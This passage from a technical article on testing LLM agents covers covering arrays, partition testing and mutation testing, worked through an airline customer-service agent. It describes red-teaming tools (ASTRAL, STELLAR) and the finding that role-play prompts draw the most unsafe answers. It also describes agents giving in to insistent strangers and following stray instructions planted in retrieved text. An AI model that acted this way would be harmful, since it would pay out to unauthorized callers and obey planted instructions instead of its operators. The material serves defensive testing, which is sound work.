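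When scoring these probes, the tester wants to see the call if the tool is permitted, but a well-behaved agent never calls a forbidden tool. If only attempted calls counted as coverage, the safest agent would score zero on forbidden tools. It makes more sense to count a forbidden pair as covered once a scenario has given the sub-agent a real reason to make the call and the log shows what it did instead, such as refusing or handing the customer to the right specialist. Even then, the test covers only the reasons for making the call that the tester thought of.

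Testing every part of an agent also doesn't show that it works correctly. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools in the airline example return malformed data, the agent sometimes built a plausible answer from it. The test still passed, because it checked only that the agent called the tool, didn't crash, replied and didn't show the customer the raw error.

Developers' own tests miss much of the code that runs this structure. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, published in October 2026, sampled 700 branch conditions from ten widely used open-source agents. These are the points where the harness chooses what to do next based on the model's output. Existing tests exercised every outcome for about a quarter of the conditions and no outcome for half. Coverage was worst for orchestration, the code that orders steps and passes work between sub-agents. Tests fully covered only 14 of its 98 conditions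 and never exercised 62. Coverage was better for the code that handles tool calls, where tests fully covered 63 of 165 conditions. One likely reason is that tool calls follow a fixed format that developers can easily imitate, while orchestration depends on everything earlier in the conversation.

These figures measure tests of ordinary code, in which developers typically replace the model with prepared replies. Full coverage of an orchestration condition shows that the code can take each branch, but not that a real model will send a customer to the right sub-agent. The researchers also built a tool that writes tests for the neglected code, and those tests exposed 122 bugs, of which developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper appeared. Good coverage is achievable, though, since tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent whose developers maintain reusable helpers for imitating model replies,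 executed 93% of the lines that depend on model output, compared with an average of 44% across the ten agents.

### Whether groups beat random choice

Dividing situations into cells takes work, and researchers argued for years about whether it finds more faults than choosing tests at random. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the argument to two books from the late 1970s. Myers called random testing probably the poorest method available, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for a program's final tests. Duran and Ntafos ran simulations in 1984 and found that cells helped only slightly. Hamlet and Taylor report that 32 random tests did as well on average as one test in each of 25 cells. They found this counterintuitive, so they varied the number of cells, the failure rates and the number of tests per cell, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective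 as testing by cell.

These comparisons use the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. If a share θ of all situations fail, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If the tester instead runs nᵢ tests in cell i, where a share θᵢ of situations fail, the probability is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ.

Suppose there are 1,000 situations, of which ten always fail, and the budget allows ten tests.

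| How the tester chooses the ten tests | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 situations | 9.6% |
| One per cell, where nine cells hold one harmless situation each and the tenth holds the other 991 | 1.0% |
| One per cell, with ten cells of 100 and one failure in each | 9.6% |
| One per cell, with ten cells of 100 and all the failures in one cell | 10% |
| One per cell, where one cell holds the ten failures and nothing else | 100% |

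The second row is so poor because nine of the ten tests go to situations that can't fail. In the last row, one test in the right cell is enough. Weyuker and Jeng's explanation for the earlier results, in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991), was that cells help when they group failures together and can make testing much less effective when they don't. They also proved that using equal-sized cells with the same number of tests in each never does worse than choosing tests at random.

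Chen and Yu extended this to cells of any size, provided that the number of tests in each cell is proportional to its size. Their proof uses the fact that, with proportional allocation, the average chance that a test misses is exactly 1 − θ. The chance that all n tests miss is the product of their individual chances, and for a given average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal. So the chance that all n tests miss is at most (1 − θ)^n, which is the chance that n random tests all miss. Chen and Yu later proved that any other allocation does worse than random testing for some arrangement of failures.

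The guarantee is useful, but the gain is often small. In the example, it raises the chance from 9.6% to at most 10%. Chen and colleagues describe researchers who planted errors in published programs and ran one test in each equal-sized cell. The improvement over random testing averaged about 7.5% and ranged from statistically insignificant to 27%.

The situations that an agent accepting free text might face can't be counted, so a cell's size has to be measured by its share of real calls. Allocating tests strictly in proportion to size then leaves rare cells with almost none. Chen and colleagues describe a compromise that starts with one test in every cell and gives each further test to the cell with the fewest tests relative to its size. With the airline's call shares from the weighting example, this rule divides 20 scenarios into 13 look-ups, three rebookings, two cancellations, one refund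 and one out-of-scope request.

That division is sensible for a tester who has no idea where the failures are, as Chen and colleagues assume. The airline's tester probably has some idea. Suppose one call in a thousand comes from an insistent stranger asking for a refund, and the agent gives in to a fifth of these callers. A random sample of 300 calls would catch this failure only 6% of the time, while ten scenarios written for such calls would catch it 89% of the time. Hamlet and Taylor likewise concluded from their simulations that grouping helps when it sends more tests to places where failures are likely. They also considered it the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up in a random sample.

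### Whether a language model treats a cell alike

Testing one situation per cell assumes that if the program passes one test from a cell, it would pass them all. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) calls this the *uniformity hypothesis*. Hamlet and Taylor point out that this is a strong assumption, because if it held for every cell, passing one test in each would prove the program correct. For conventional software, a programmer can at least check whether two inputs follow the same path through the code. That check isn't available for a language model, which may also respond differently to a change of wording or an irrelevant detail that the tester never thought of as a factor.

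*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) provides some evidence on how often this happens. In this system, a language model examines a failed run and proposes an explanation, including the condition that triggered the error. The system then builds *sibling* tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the task around it. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet correctly but stopped before saving the requested report, a sibling task might have it query a database and save the result in a different format. The same agent attempts each sibling, up to three times in the paper's searches, and a language model judges whether the same error has recurred.

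The researchers had 239 proposed explanations and tested 119 of them within their budget. For 25 of those, they completed fewer than three siblings, too few for a verdict. The other 94 divided as follows:

| Did the error recur? | Explanations | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|---|
| In none of the siblings | 48 | 51% |
| In some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 | 28% |
| In at least two-thirds | 20 | 21% |

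A tester who knew the trigger would have put the original task and its siblings in the same cell. In about half of these cases, the tester would then have missed the error by choosing any of the siblings to represent the cell. Some explanations may have been wrong, so that the siblings preserved a condition unrelated to the failure. Some errors may also have been rare accidents that a few more attempts would have reproduced. But a tester choosing cells before release also has to guess what triggers failures, usually with less evidence than a failed run provides, so the result is still a good reason not to rely on one scenario per cell.

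Testing several varied scenarios per cell is much safer than testing one. If the agent fails every time in a third of a cell's situations, one randomly chosen scenario has a 33% chance of exposing the problem, three have a 70% chance and five have an 87% chance. The chances are lower if the agent fails on only some runs of those situations.

A language model can write the variations, but they need to be checked. Huang and colleagues first checked automatically that a correct solution to each candidate task passed and that doing nothing failed. The model that built the task then reviewed it in a separate session. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the automatic check rejected 349 candidates and the model's review rejected another 638. The most common fault was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work.

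When two scenarios from the same cell repeatedly give different results, the tester should look for the difference between them and consider making it a factor. If the airline agent correctly refuses a stranger's refund request in English but pays the refund when the request is in Spanish, the caller's language should be a factor, and the tester should split every cell that involves a refund by language.

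## Covering combinations of conditions

The airline agent might handle insistent callers and booking-system errors correctly when each occurs alone, yet issue a refund twice when an insistent caller encounters a system that is returning errors. Only a scenario with both conditions can expose that fault. A set of scenarios has *pairwise coverage* if it includes every combination of values for every pair of factors, and *t-way coverage* if it does the same for every set of t factors. A covering array provides this coverage in as few rows as possible, with a scenario in each row and a factor in each column.

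### How one scenario covers many pairs

If three of the airline's factors are limited to two values each, they have eight possible combinations, but four scenarios are enough to cover every pair of values from different factors.

| Scenario | Tool response | Caller pressure | Stray instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | none | absent |
| 2 | normal | insistent | present |
| 3 | error | none | present |
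| 4 | error | insistent | absent |

Scenario 1 covers three pairs: a normal response with no pressure, a normal response with no stray instruction, and no pressure with no stray instruction. The four scenarios cover all 12 pairs, each exactly once. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial, uses the same arrangement for three on-off switches. No scenario combines an error, an insistent caller and a stray instruction, so these four tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present.

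With all six airline factors at their full lists of values, there are 132 pairs of values. Each scenario covers 15 of them, because there are 15 ways to choose two factors from six. Dividing 132 by 15 suggests that nine scenarios might do, but they can't. Request type has five values and caller's authority has three, which makes 15 combinations of those two factors alone, and a scenario can contain only one of them. The same reasoning gives a minimum for larger combinations:

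| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one scenario | Minimum number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 132 | 15 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| Three-way | 506 | 20 | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 |
| Four-way | 1,071 | 15 | 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 |
| All six factors | 540 | 1 | 540 |

A real table may need more rows than the minimum, but 15 rows are enough for pairwise coverage of these factors if every combination is possible.

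Choosing combinations at random takes more tests to get the same coverage. Fifteen random combinations of the airline's values would miss about 27 of the 132 pairs on average, and getting that average below one would take about 57. The gap widens for larger problems. For ten factors with four values each, NIST reports that 151 tests cover every three-way combination, while random selection needs more than 900.

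### Why size depends so much on t

For n factors with v values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n. Suppose a tester fills in a table of N rows at random. A particular combination of t values appears in any one row with probability 1/v^t, so the chance that it is missing from the whole table is (1 − 1/v^t)^N, or roughly e^(−N/v^t). There are C(n, t) × v^t combinations to cover, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. The expected number of missing combinations therefore falls below one once N exceeds

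v^t × ln(C(n, t) × v^t).

If random tables of that size miss fewer than one combination on average, at least one of them must cover every combination. The required size grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, but exponentially with t.

Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of settings when each factor is either on or off. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that N tests can cover up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Six tests are enough for 10 factors, and ten for 126. NIST's tutorial describes a control panel with 34 switches and about 17 billion possible settings. For that panel, 33 tests cover every three-way combination and 85 cover every four-way combination.

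Raising t requires many more tests. The tutorial's Android phone example has nine settings with three to five values each, which makes 172,800 combinations. Pairwise coverage takes 29 tests, three-way 137, four-way 625, five-way 2,532 and six-way 9,168.

Long lists of values also increase the number of scenarios. If the airline's tester added the caller's language as a factor with ten values, pairwise coverage would need at least 50 scenarios, because each language must be paired with each of the five request types. Adding a factor with only two values might not require any more scenarios. A tester who wants a small suite should therefore shorten the lists of values before dropping factors.

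### Building the table and excluding the impossible

Software usually builds these tables. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several generators, including NIST's free tool ACTS. One common approach adds one row at a time, trying to cover as many of the missing combinations as possible with each. Another adds one factor at a time. For the airline, it would start with the 15 combinations of request type and authority, fill in a column for the policy verdict to cover as many new pairs as possible, and then add rows for any pairs still missing. Neither approach guarantees the smallest table.

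The tester also has to tell the generator which combinations are impossible. Deleting impossible tests afterwards can also remove the only test of a valid pair, because each test covers several pairs. In one of NIST's examples, ten tests cover every pair of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database. Two of them run Internet Explorer on systems that don't support it, and deleting those two would also remove the only test of Linux with the newer internet protocol, IPv6. When the tester enters the restriction in advance, ACTS generates nine valid tests that cover every possible pair.

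Restrictions can also make a table longer, as they do for the airline. The earlier exclusions still apply: out-of-scope requests need only two scenarios, a stranger's request is always forbidden, and an allowed request never comes with an insistent caller, who would have no refusal to push against. The other four request types and three kinds of caller require at least 12 scenarios. But if each request type had only three scenarios, the stranger's would be the only forbidden one, and the suite would never test a forbidden request from an owner or a delegate. Covering those two pairs takes two more scenarios, so the minimum is 14 for the four booking requests and 16 in all. This table reaches that minimum and covers every pair that can occur:

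| | Request | Caller | Policy verdict | Tool response | Pressure | Stray instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up | stranger | forbidden | normal | insistent | absent |
| 2 | look up | owner | allowed | error | none | present |
| 3 | look up | delegate | needs approval | malformed | none | absent |
| 4 | rebook | stranger | forbidden | error | none | present |
| 5 | rebook | owner | needs approval | normal | insistent | absent |
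| 6 | rebook | delegate | allowed | malformed | none | absent |
| 7 | cancel | stranger | forbidden | malformed | insistent | present |
| 8 | cancel | owner | forbidden | normal | none | absent |
| 9 | cancel | delegate | allowed | normal | none | absent |
| 10 | cancel | delegate | needs approval | error | insistent | present |
| 11 | refund | stranger | forbidden | normal | insistent | present |
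| 12 | refund | delegate | forbidden | error | insistent | absent |
| 13 | refund | owner | allowed | normal | none | present |
| 14 | refund | owner | needs approval | malformed | none | absent |
| 15 | out of scope | any | any | any | none | any |
| 16 | out of scope | any | any | any | insistent | any |

Serra and colleagues note that forbidding certain pairs makes finding the smallest table NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, using a slightly longer table adds only a few scenarios.

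A pair can appear in the table without the agent encountering it. Only scenario 4 has the booking system return an error during a rebooking, and its caller is a stranger. If the agent refuses the stranger before calling the booking system, it never receives the error, and nobody has tested how it handles a failed rebooking. Scenario 7 has the same problem with malformed responses to cancellations. Testers call this *masking*. They can detect it by checking each run's log for the conditions the scenario was supposed to create, and then add scenarios for the pairs that didn't occur.

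A tester can cover some requests more thoroughly than others. Refunds are the airline's riskiest requests, so the tester might want to test them with every combination of caller, pressure and stray instruction. The table contains four of these 12 combinations. Adding the other eight would bring the suite to 24 scenarios, far fewer than three-way coverage of everything would take.

The same arithmetic can measure how many combinations a handwritten suite covers. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) lists results for conventional suites designed without covering arrays. A suite for spacecraft control covered 94% of pairs and 83% of three-way combinations. One for train control covered 83% of pairs and 55% of three-way combinations. Six suites for data analytics covered between 12% and 65% of pairs. An agent team could label its existing scenarios with the six factors and list the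 missing pairs in an afternoon, without changing how it writes scenarios.

### How many conditions it takes to trigger a failure

Covering pairs is worthwhile only if failures depend on few conditions at once. NIST researchers examined this by going through reports of real failures and counting the conditions needed to reproduce each one. If a microwave oven fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and processing scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. These included:

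| Software | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Recalled medical devices | Testing all pairs could detect 97% of the flaws |
| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures |
| NASA spacecraft planner, correctness and convergence faults | Testing all pairs detected more than 80% |
| NASA spacecraft planner, engine and interface faults | Testing all pairs detected about half |

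A tutorial from SBA Research (2019) adds that a single condition caused 65% of the medical-device faults. The most complex medical-device failure needed four conditions, and no browser or server failure needed more than six. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* collects six studies, including later ones on network security and aircraft collision avoidance. The most complex failure in each study needed between four and six conditions. The collision-avoidance study used faults planted by researchers, while the others used natural ones.

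NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns against testing only pairs of conditions, because many failures appear only when more than two conditions hold at once. It recommends four-way to six-way coverage for strong assurance. For the browser and server, pairwise testing could have missed more than a fifth of failures. Four-way coverage of the airline's factors takes at least 135 scenarios before exclusions, so following NIST's advice would require a much larger suite than most agent teams have.

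Only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. If complicated failures are harder to describe, those 109 would make failures look simpler than they are. The counts for the browser and server may instead be too high, because the researchers counted a condition as necessary when a report left it unclear.

A bigger difficulty is that the software studied was unlike a conversational agent. The medical devices were mostly small or medium-sized embedded systems, and the rest were conventional programs such as a browser, a web server and scientific databases. Kuhn and colleagues claim that covering small combinations can be as good as testing everything, provided the software does not depend on complex sequences of events and its inputs have a small set of distinct values. An agent that holds a conversation meets neither condition. A caller who proves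 her identity and then asks for a refund may get a different response from one who asks, is refused, and then proves her identity, even if both calls have the same values for all six factors.

### Interactions in language models

All the available experiments on language models used chat or question-answering systems, not agents that change records or move money, but they still give some idea of how conditions combine.

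The most direct measurement comes from *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six models multiple-choice questions from two collections totalling about 30,000, in 32 versions, one for each combination of five two-valued factors. The first factor was whether the model's instructions put accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were whether the user's message used each of four manipulative styles: demands for obedience, insults, approval that depended on compliance, and "reality denial", which told the model to accept the user's account and ignore contrary facts. To measure deference, the researchers had the user's message suggest a wrong answer and recorded whether the model accepted it.

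They then estimated how much each factor changed the odds of giving in, and how much each style's effect depended on the instructions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect of reality denial depended strongly on them. According to the fitted coefficients, reality denial multiplied the model's odds of giving in by about 3.6 when the instructions put accuracy first, but cut them by more than half when the instructions put satisfaction first. Averaged over both instructions, the effect was close to zero, so a tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that reality denial didn't matter. In the three smaller Qwen3 models, the styles' effects barely depended on the instructions.

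Some interactions are strong enough to justify testing pairs, but which ones matter depends on the model. A team that changes its agent's model can't assume the same pairs will remain harmless. The analysis covered only interactions between the instructions and each style, so it doesn't show how two styles affect each other or whether any failures require three conditions at once.

Conditions can also be dangerous together without interacting in this statistical sense. Suppose an agent wrongly pays a refund 1% of the time, and each of four conditions independently triples the odds. One condition raises the failure rate to 2.9%, two raise it to 8.3%, three to 21% and all four to 45%. NIST's count is based on the assumption that a failure needs a definite number of conditions, but this failure can happen with none and becomes more likely with each one added. A pairwise table would include every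 pair of conditions, but running each scenario once could easily miss a failure that happens 8% of the time.

### Do covering tables find more failures?

In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) built a safety-testing tool around three factors: 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. A language model wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, making 1,260 in all. Covering every combination of the three factors gives three-way coverage. The tool can also use pairwise selection, which would need at least 84 combinations, but the researchers didn't test whether a smaller set would find the same problems.

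The experiment compared these prompts with 1,260 from an existing collection, on seven chat models. On five of them, at least two of the tool's three configurations more than doubled the number of unsafe answers. The best configuration produced 22% more unsafe answers on Llama 3 and 31% more on Vicuna. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of balanced combinations from the benefit of better prompts, because the model that wrote the new ones had seen examples of prompts that had already produced unsafe answers, and one configuration also searched recent news.

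The results by factor still help someone choose what to vary. Role-play was the most effective writing style overall, followed by technical language, though neither worked well on the two Llama models. No persuasion technique stood out across the models. Each prompt ran only once on each model, so small differences may be due to chance.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison, testing an evolutionary search against four-way combinatorial selection, random selection and ASTRAL. The search starts with random combinations of factor values, uses a language model to turn each one into a request, and scores the system's responses. It then recombines and alters the combinations that came closest to failing or failed most badly. One set of tests sent six models harmful requests that varied across eight factors. The other used two in-car assistants that recommend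 places to go, including an industrial system from BMW, with 13 factors and more than 11 million possible combinations.

Within the same time limit, the search found the most failures on every system. On average, its failure rate was 2.2 times that of the best alternative in the safety tests and 2.5 times in the navigation tests. In the safety tests, the share of its requests that produced failures ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B. Four-way selection performed about as well as random selection.

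Finding more failures isn't the same as finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters and measured the share of clusters that each method reached:

| System | Search | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| Safety, Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| Safety, DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Safety, Qwen3-8B | 86% | 91% | 91% |
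| Safety, GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| Safety, GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Open navigation assistant, GPT-5-Chat | 96% | 88% | 87% |
| BMW navigation assistant, GPT-5-Chat | 99% | 95% | 96% |

On four of the six models in the safety tests, the search found more failures but fewer kinds of failure, probably because it kept returning to weaknesses it had already found. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarer, it found both more failures and more kinds. A team that wants to know whether an agent can fail badly might therefore use search, while a team that wants a broad list of faults to fix has good reason to spread its scenarios out.

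Four-way and random selection may have shown no difference because the runs were long, at about 1,000 tests each. With that many tests, random selection probably covers nearly every pair of conditions and many larger combinations. Covering arrays save the most when each scenario is expensive and the suite has only tens of scenarios, as many agent suites do, but none of these studies tested that case. Whether higher coverage predicts finding more faults is a separate question.

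### Where the factors come from

A covering array guarantees coverage only of the factors and values included in it, so the airline agent can pass all 16 scenarios and still mishandle refund requests in Spanish. Even researchers with similar aims choose different factors. ASTRAL used three for safety testing, while STELLAR used eight, adding features such as politeness, slang, filler words and misspellings. For the navigation tests, the researchers took some factors from the database of places and others from real conversations and BMW's experts. Combining sources makes sense for an agent team too, since the database and tool definitions suggest factors that are easy to miss in transcripts, and vice versa.

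With free text, the values are harder to choose than the factors. A browser setting is either on or off, but an insistent caller might plead, threaten to sue or calmly repeat the same question 12 times. An "insistent" entry in a table covers only the version the writer chose for that scenario. The text may also not match its label. When two experts reviewed 50 requests that STELLAR's language model wrote for the navigation tests, they judged 93.5% valid on average. With agents, a tester should check that the simulated caller pushed back before counting the scenario as a test of pressure.

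In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain the factors from the model itself. They fed 100 harmful prompts into a model, recorded its internal activations and used a standard statistical method to reduce them to 64 main directions of variation, which they treat as safety concepts. A prompt activates a concept if its projection along that direction exceeds a threshold. Their pairwise score is the share of the 2,016 possible concept pairs that at least one prompt in the suite activates together. Unlike ordinary pairwise coverage, it doesn't require prompts that activate only one concept in a pair, or neither.

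Padding one collection of harmful prompts with harmless ones raised the score by only 0.4% on average across three chat models. But the score was less useful for identifying valuable tests. Adding prompts that had made the model misbehave raised it by 6.9%, barely more than the 6.0% from adding ordinary harmful prompts. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the original suite already scored 1.00, so adding prompts couldn't raise the score. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which most companies building on a commercial model don't have. It still depends on people to choose the 100 initial prompts that determine the directions, and testers can't tell from a direction in the model's activations what scenario to write next.

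### The missing count for agents

NIST could recommend four-way to six-way coverage because it had counted how many conditions combined to cause real failures. No comparable count appears to exist for agents. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) studied bugs that appear only after a particular response from the model, covering their symptoms and the model behaviour that triggered them. It drew on issue reports up to April 2026 from four open-source projects, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini-CLI. *When Agents Fail* (2026) classified 951 posts about agent bugs by type, cause, effect and the component involved. Both are useful for choosing which factors to test, but neither reports how many conditions had to hold at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a joint project with Virginia Tech, is developing coverage methods for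 AI, with self-driving cars as its main example.

Experiments on agents suggest that small test suites leave many combinations untested. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) generated tests of unsafe tool calls in two simulated environments and increased the number of tests from 10 to 100. Larger sets kept revealing unsafe patterns that rules drawn from existing benchmarks didn't cover, although each increase revealed fewer new ones. The experiment measured how varied the patterns were, not how many conditions produced each one, so it doesn't show whether a team should choose pairwise or four-way coverage.

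A team could use its failure logs to count how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. For each failed scenario, the tester changes one condition at a time back to its ordinary value and checks whether the agent still fails. If the agent pays a stranger's refund only when the caller is insistent and the booking contains a stray instruction, the failure depends on four conditions: request type, authority, pressure and the stray instruction. After analyzing a few dozen failures this way, the team could tell whether testing pairs of conditions is enough for that agent, at least for the conditions the team has thought of.

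NIST's tutorial describes a quicker way to narrow down the cause of a failure in conventional software. The tester lists the combinations in the failed tests and crosses out any that also appear in a passed test. This works only if the same input always produces the same result. Suppose an agent pays an insistent stranger's refund on 30% of runs. Scenario 11 in the airline table contains that combination and will pass 70% of the time, so a tester who ran it only once would probably cross out the true cause. After each change of condition, the tester needs to run the scenario repeatedly before concluding that the failure has gone away.

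## Scoring a suite with deliberately broken agents

A suite can cover every pair of conditions and still miss an obvious fault. In Scenario 11 of the airline table, an insistent stranger asks for a refund. If the grader checked only that the agent replied politely, it would pass an agent that refunds every stranger who asks. Mutation testing can reveal this weakness. The tester deliberately breaks the agent in many small ways and counts how many of the broken versions fail the suite. Kahani and Bagherzadeh, who adapted the method to agents in 2026, trace it to a 1978 article on conventional programs by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward.

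The tester makes the mutants, runs the suite on the original agent and on each mutant, and decides which mutants the suite killed. The tester then sets aside any mutants that no scenario could distinguish from the original and divides the number killed by the number remaining to get the mutation score. Each remaining mutant that survived suggests a scenario to write.

### Making the mutants

Each mutant differs from the original agent in one respect. If a mutant had three faults and failed a scenario, the tester would know that the suite had detected at least one of them, but it might still miss the others.

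A rule for making one kind of change is called a mutation operator. Kahani and Bagherzadeh define fourteen for agents made up of several sub-agents:

| Part of the agent | What the operators do |
|---|---|
| Handoffs | Remove one, redirect it to a different sub-agent, reverse it, or add one that shouldn't exist |
| Tools | Take away a permitted tool, replace it with another, make it return errors or malformed data, or rename it |
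| Restrictions | Permit a forbidden tool, delete a restriction without granting permission, or forbid a tool the sub-agent needs |
| Sub-agents and instructions | Remove a sub-agent, swap the instructions of two sub-agents, or erase a sub-agent's instructions |

Software applies each operator wherever it fits. OpenAI's small airline example, with three sub-agents and two tools, yields 35 mutants. None come from reversing handoffs, because every handoff already has a return handoff, or from swapping instructions, because the two specialists have the same instructions.

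Bhardwaj's operators also replace the model with a rival or an older version, cut the context short, add irrelevant documents to it, or shuffle the order of its documents. Other operators make smaller changes to the instructions, such as dropping one, reordering them, or replacing "summarize" with "condense". Some of these changes aren't faults. An agent should behave the same when a word is replaced with a synonym, so a suite that reports no difference is right. It makes sense to score a suite only on changes the team would regret releasing.

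For the single airline agent used throughout, the obvious things to mutate are its policy and its tools. The 16 scenarios that cover every pair of conditions could expose these mutants:

| Mutant | Scenarios that could expose it |
|---|---|
| No instruction to check the caller's right to the booking | 1, 4, 7 and 11, where the caller is a stranger |
| No cancellation tool | 9, an allowed cancellation |
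| No supervisor approval for refunds above $500 | 14, a refund that needs approval |
| No instruction to ignore commands in retrieved text | 2, 4, 7, 10, 11 and 13, where a stray instruction is present |
| Refunds allowed within 48 hours instead of 24 | Possibly none |

The 48-hour mutant behaves differently from the original only when a customer bought the ticket between 24 and 48 hours ago. If the ticket in scenario 13 is an hour old and the one in scenario 12 is a month old, the mutant gives the right answer in both. The suite would then miss a fault that could cost the airline money every day, even though it covers every pair. Adding a scenario in which a customer requests a refund 24 hours and one minute after purchase would expose the fault.

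### Deciding whether a mutant is dead

With conventional software, a mutant dies when a test's output changes. An agent produces a log as well as a reply, and the tester has to decide which changes matter. Kahani and Bagherzadeh use three criteria:

| Criterion | The suite kills a mutant when |
|---|---|
| Structural | The mutant uses different tools, makes different handoffs, or triggers different restrictions, regardless of order |
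| Outcome | The order of tool calls and handoffs changes, or the agent now refuses or can't do a task it used to complete |
| Safety | The mutant succeeds in calling a tool that the original forbids |

Suppose the FAQ search starts returning errors. The agent still calls it, so the fault may go undetected under the structural criterion. It is detected under the outcome criterion because the agent can no longer answer the customer.

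All three criteria compare the mutant's log with the original's or with its restrictions. None of them uses the suite's own graders, so a suite can get credit for killing a mutant that its graders would have passed. A team that decides releases by pass rate should count a kill only when the mutant fails a scenario that the original passes, which will usually give a lower score.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to ordinary code. The researchers first ran the tests on the unmutated code and recorded which ones passed. They counted a mutant as killed only if it made one of those tests fail or crash, and they excluded mutants that broke before the tests could start. An agent team should exclude such mutants too, because a mutant whose harness crashes on loading fails every scenario, whether or not the scenarios are any good.

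*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used a judge's verdicts to decide which mutants its tests killed. With five runs of each test, the generated tests killed an average of 28.0 out of 32 mutants with faulty instructions, but only 17.0 out of 29 with faulty tools. Some agents compensated for a broken tool by working out the correct value from the conversation, or by detecting that the result was wrong and transferring the customer to a person, as their policy required. Conventional programs rarely repair their own faults. A surviving mutant may therefore mean that the agent is resilient rather than that the suite is weak, although the agent might fail in a conversation that doesn't contain the correct value.

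### Mutants that nothing can distinguish

An *equivalent mutant* behaves exactly like the original agent in every situation. No suite can kill it, so counting it as a miss would be unfair.

Identifying equivalent mutants takes work, but it often turns up missing tests. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) mutated the rules that decide whether an agent's action may go ahead. In one version of the rules, 45 mutants survived, 21 of which had lost a check that the role in a request was known. Some of these were equivalent because looking up an unknown role already produced the same result. Others would have reported an extra violation when an unknown role came with another problem, such as an expired credential, but no test covered that combination. Most of the other survivors were equivalent too, and the rest revealed untested boundaries, such as the exact limit on file path length.

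Those researchers could read the rules and work out what each mutant would do. Nobody can do that for a language model with one instruction missing. Bhardwaj suggests presuming a mutant equivalent to the original agent if repeated runs on several scenarios show no statistically significant difference. He acknowledges that this can discard mutants with subtle faults and so inflate the score. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count only mutants that at least one relevant scenario in their largest suite detects. That has the same drawback, because a fault that no scenario detects is left out of the score instead of counting as a miss.

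### What common kinds of suite miss

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested their method on the ten agents from their coverage study, which have 49 sub-agents, 47 tools and 403 checklist items between them. The fourteen operators produced 1,873 mutants. To limit the cost, the researchers capped the number per operator, which left 1,084, and the whole experiment took 29,601 runs. As in that study, a language model wrote a message for each checklist item. The researchers then compared four suites:

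- The full suite has a scenario for every checklist item, including an attempt to provoke each forbidden tool call.
- The developer suite imitates a quick check before release. It covers the parts of the agent within two handoffs of the sub-agent that receives the customer.
- The task-success suite reaches each sub-agent once and, if the sub-agent has any permitted tools, uses one of them.
- The random suite is a tenth of the checklist, chosen at random.

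Each scenario ran three times on the original agent and three times on the mutant. A mutant counted as killed if at least two of its three runs differed from the original's majority result.

| Suite | Structural score | Outcome score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

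The safety column covers 177 mutants that could make a forbidden call, and the developer suite missed 44% of them. The three smaller suites rarely try to provoke such calls. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that if the model never made a forbidden call unprovoked, suites that don't try to provoke one would score zero. A better-behaved model would therefore make a missing restriction harder to notice, but the restriction would still be missing when someone found a way to provoke the call.

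Scores also vary widely by type of fault. These are some of the outcome scores:

| Fault | Developer | Task-success | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool removed | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.710 |
| Tool returns errors or malformed data | 0.726 | 0.258 | 0.113 |
| Forbidden tool permitted | 0.616 | 0.568 | 0.488 |
| Sub-agent's instructions erased | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.270 |
| Restriction deleted | 0.280 | 0.200 | 0.190 |

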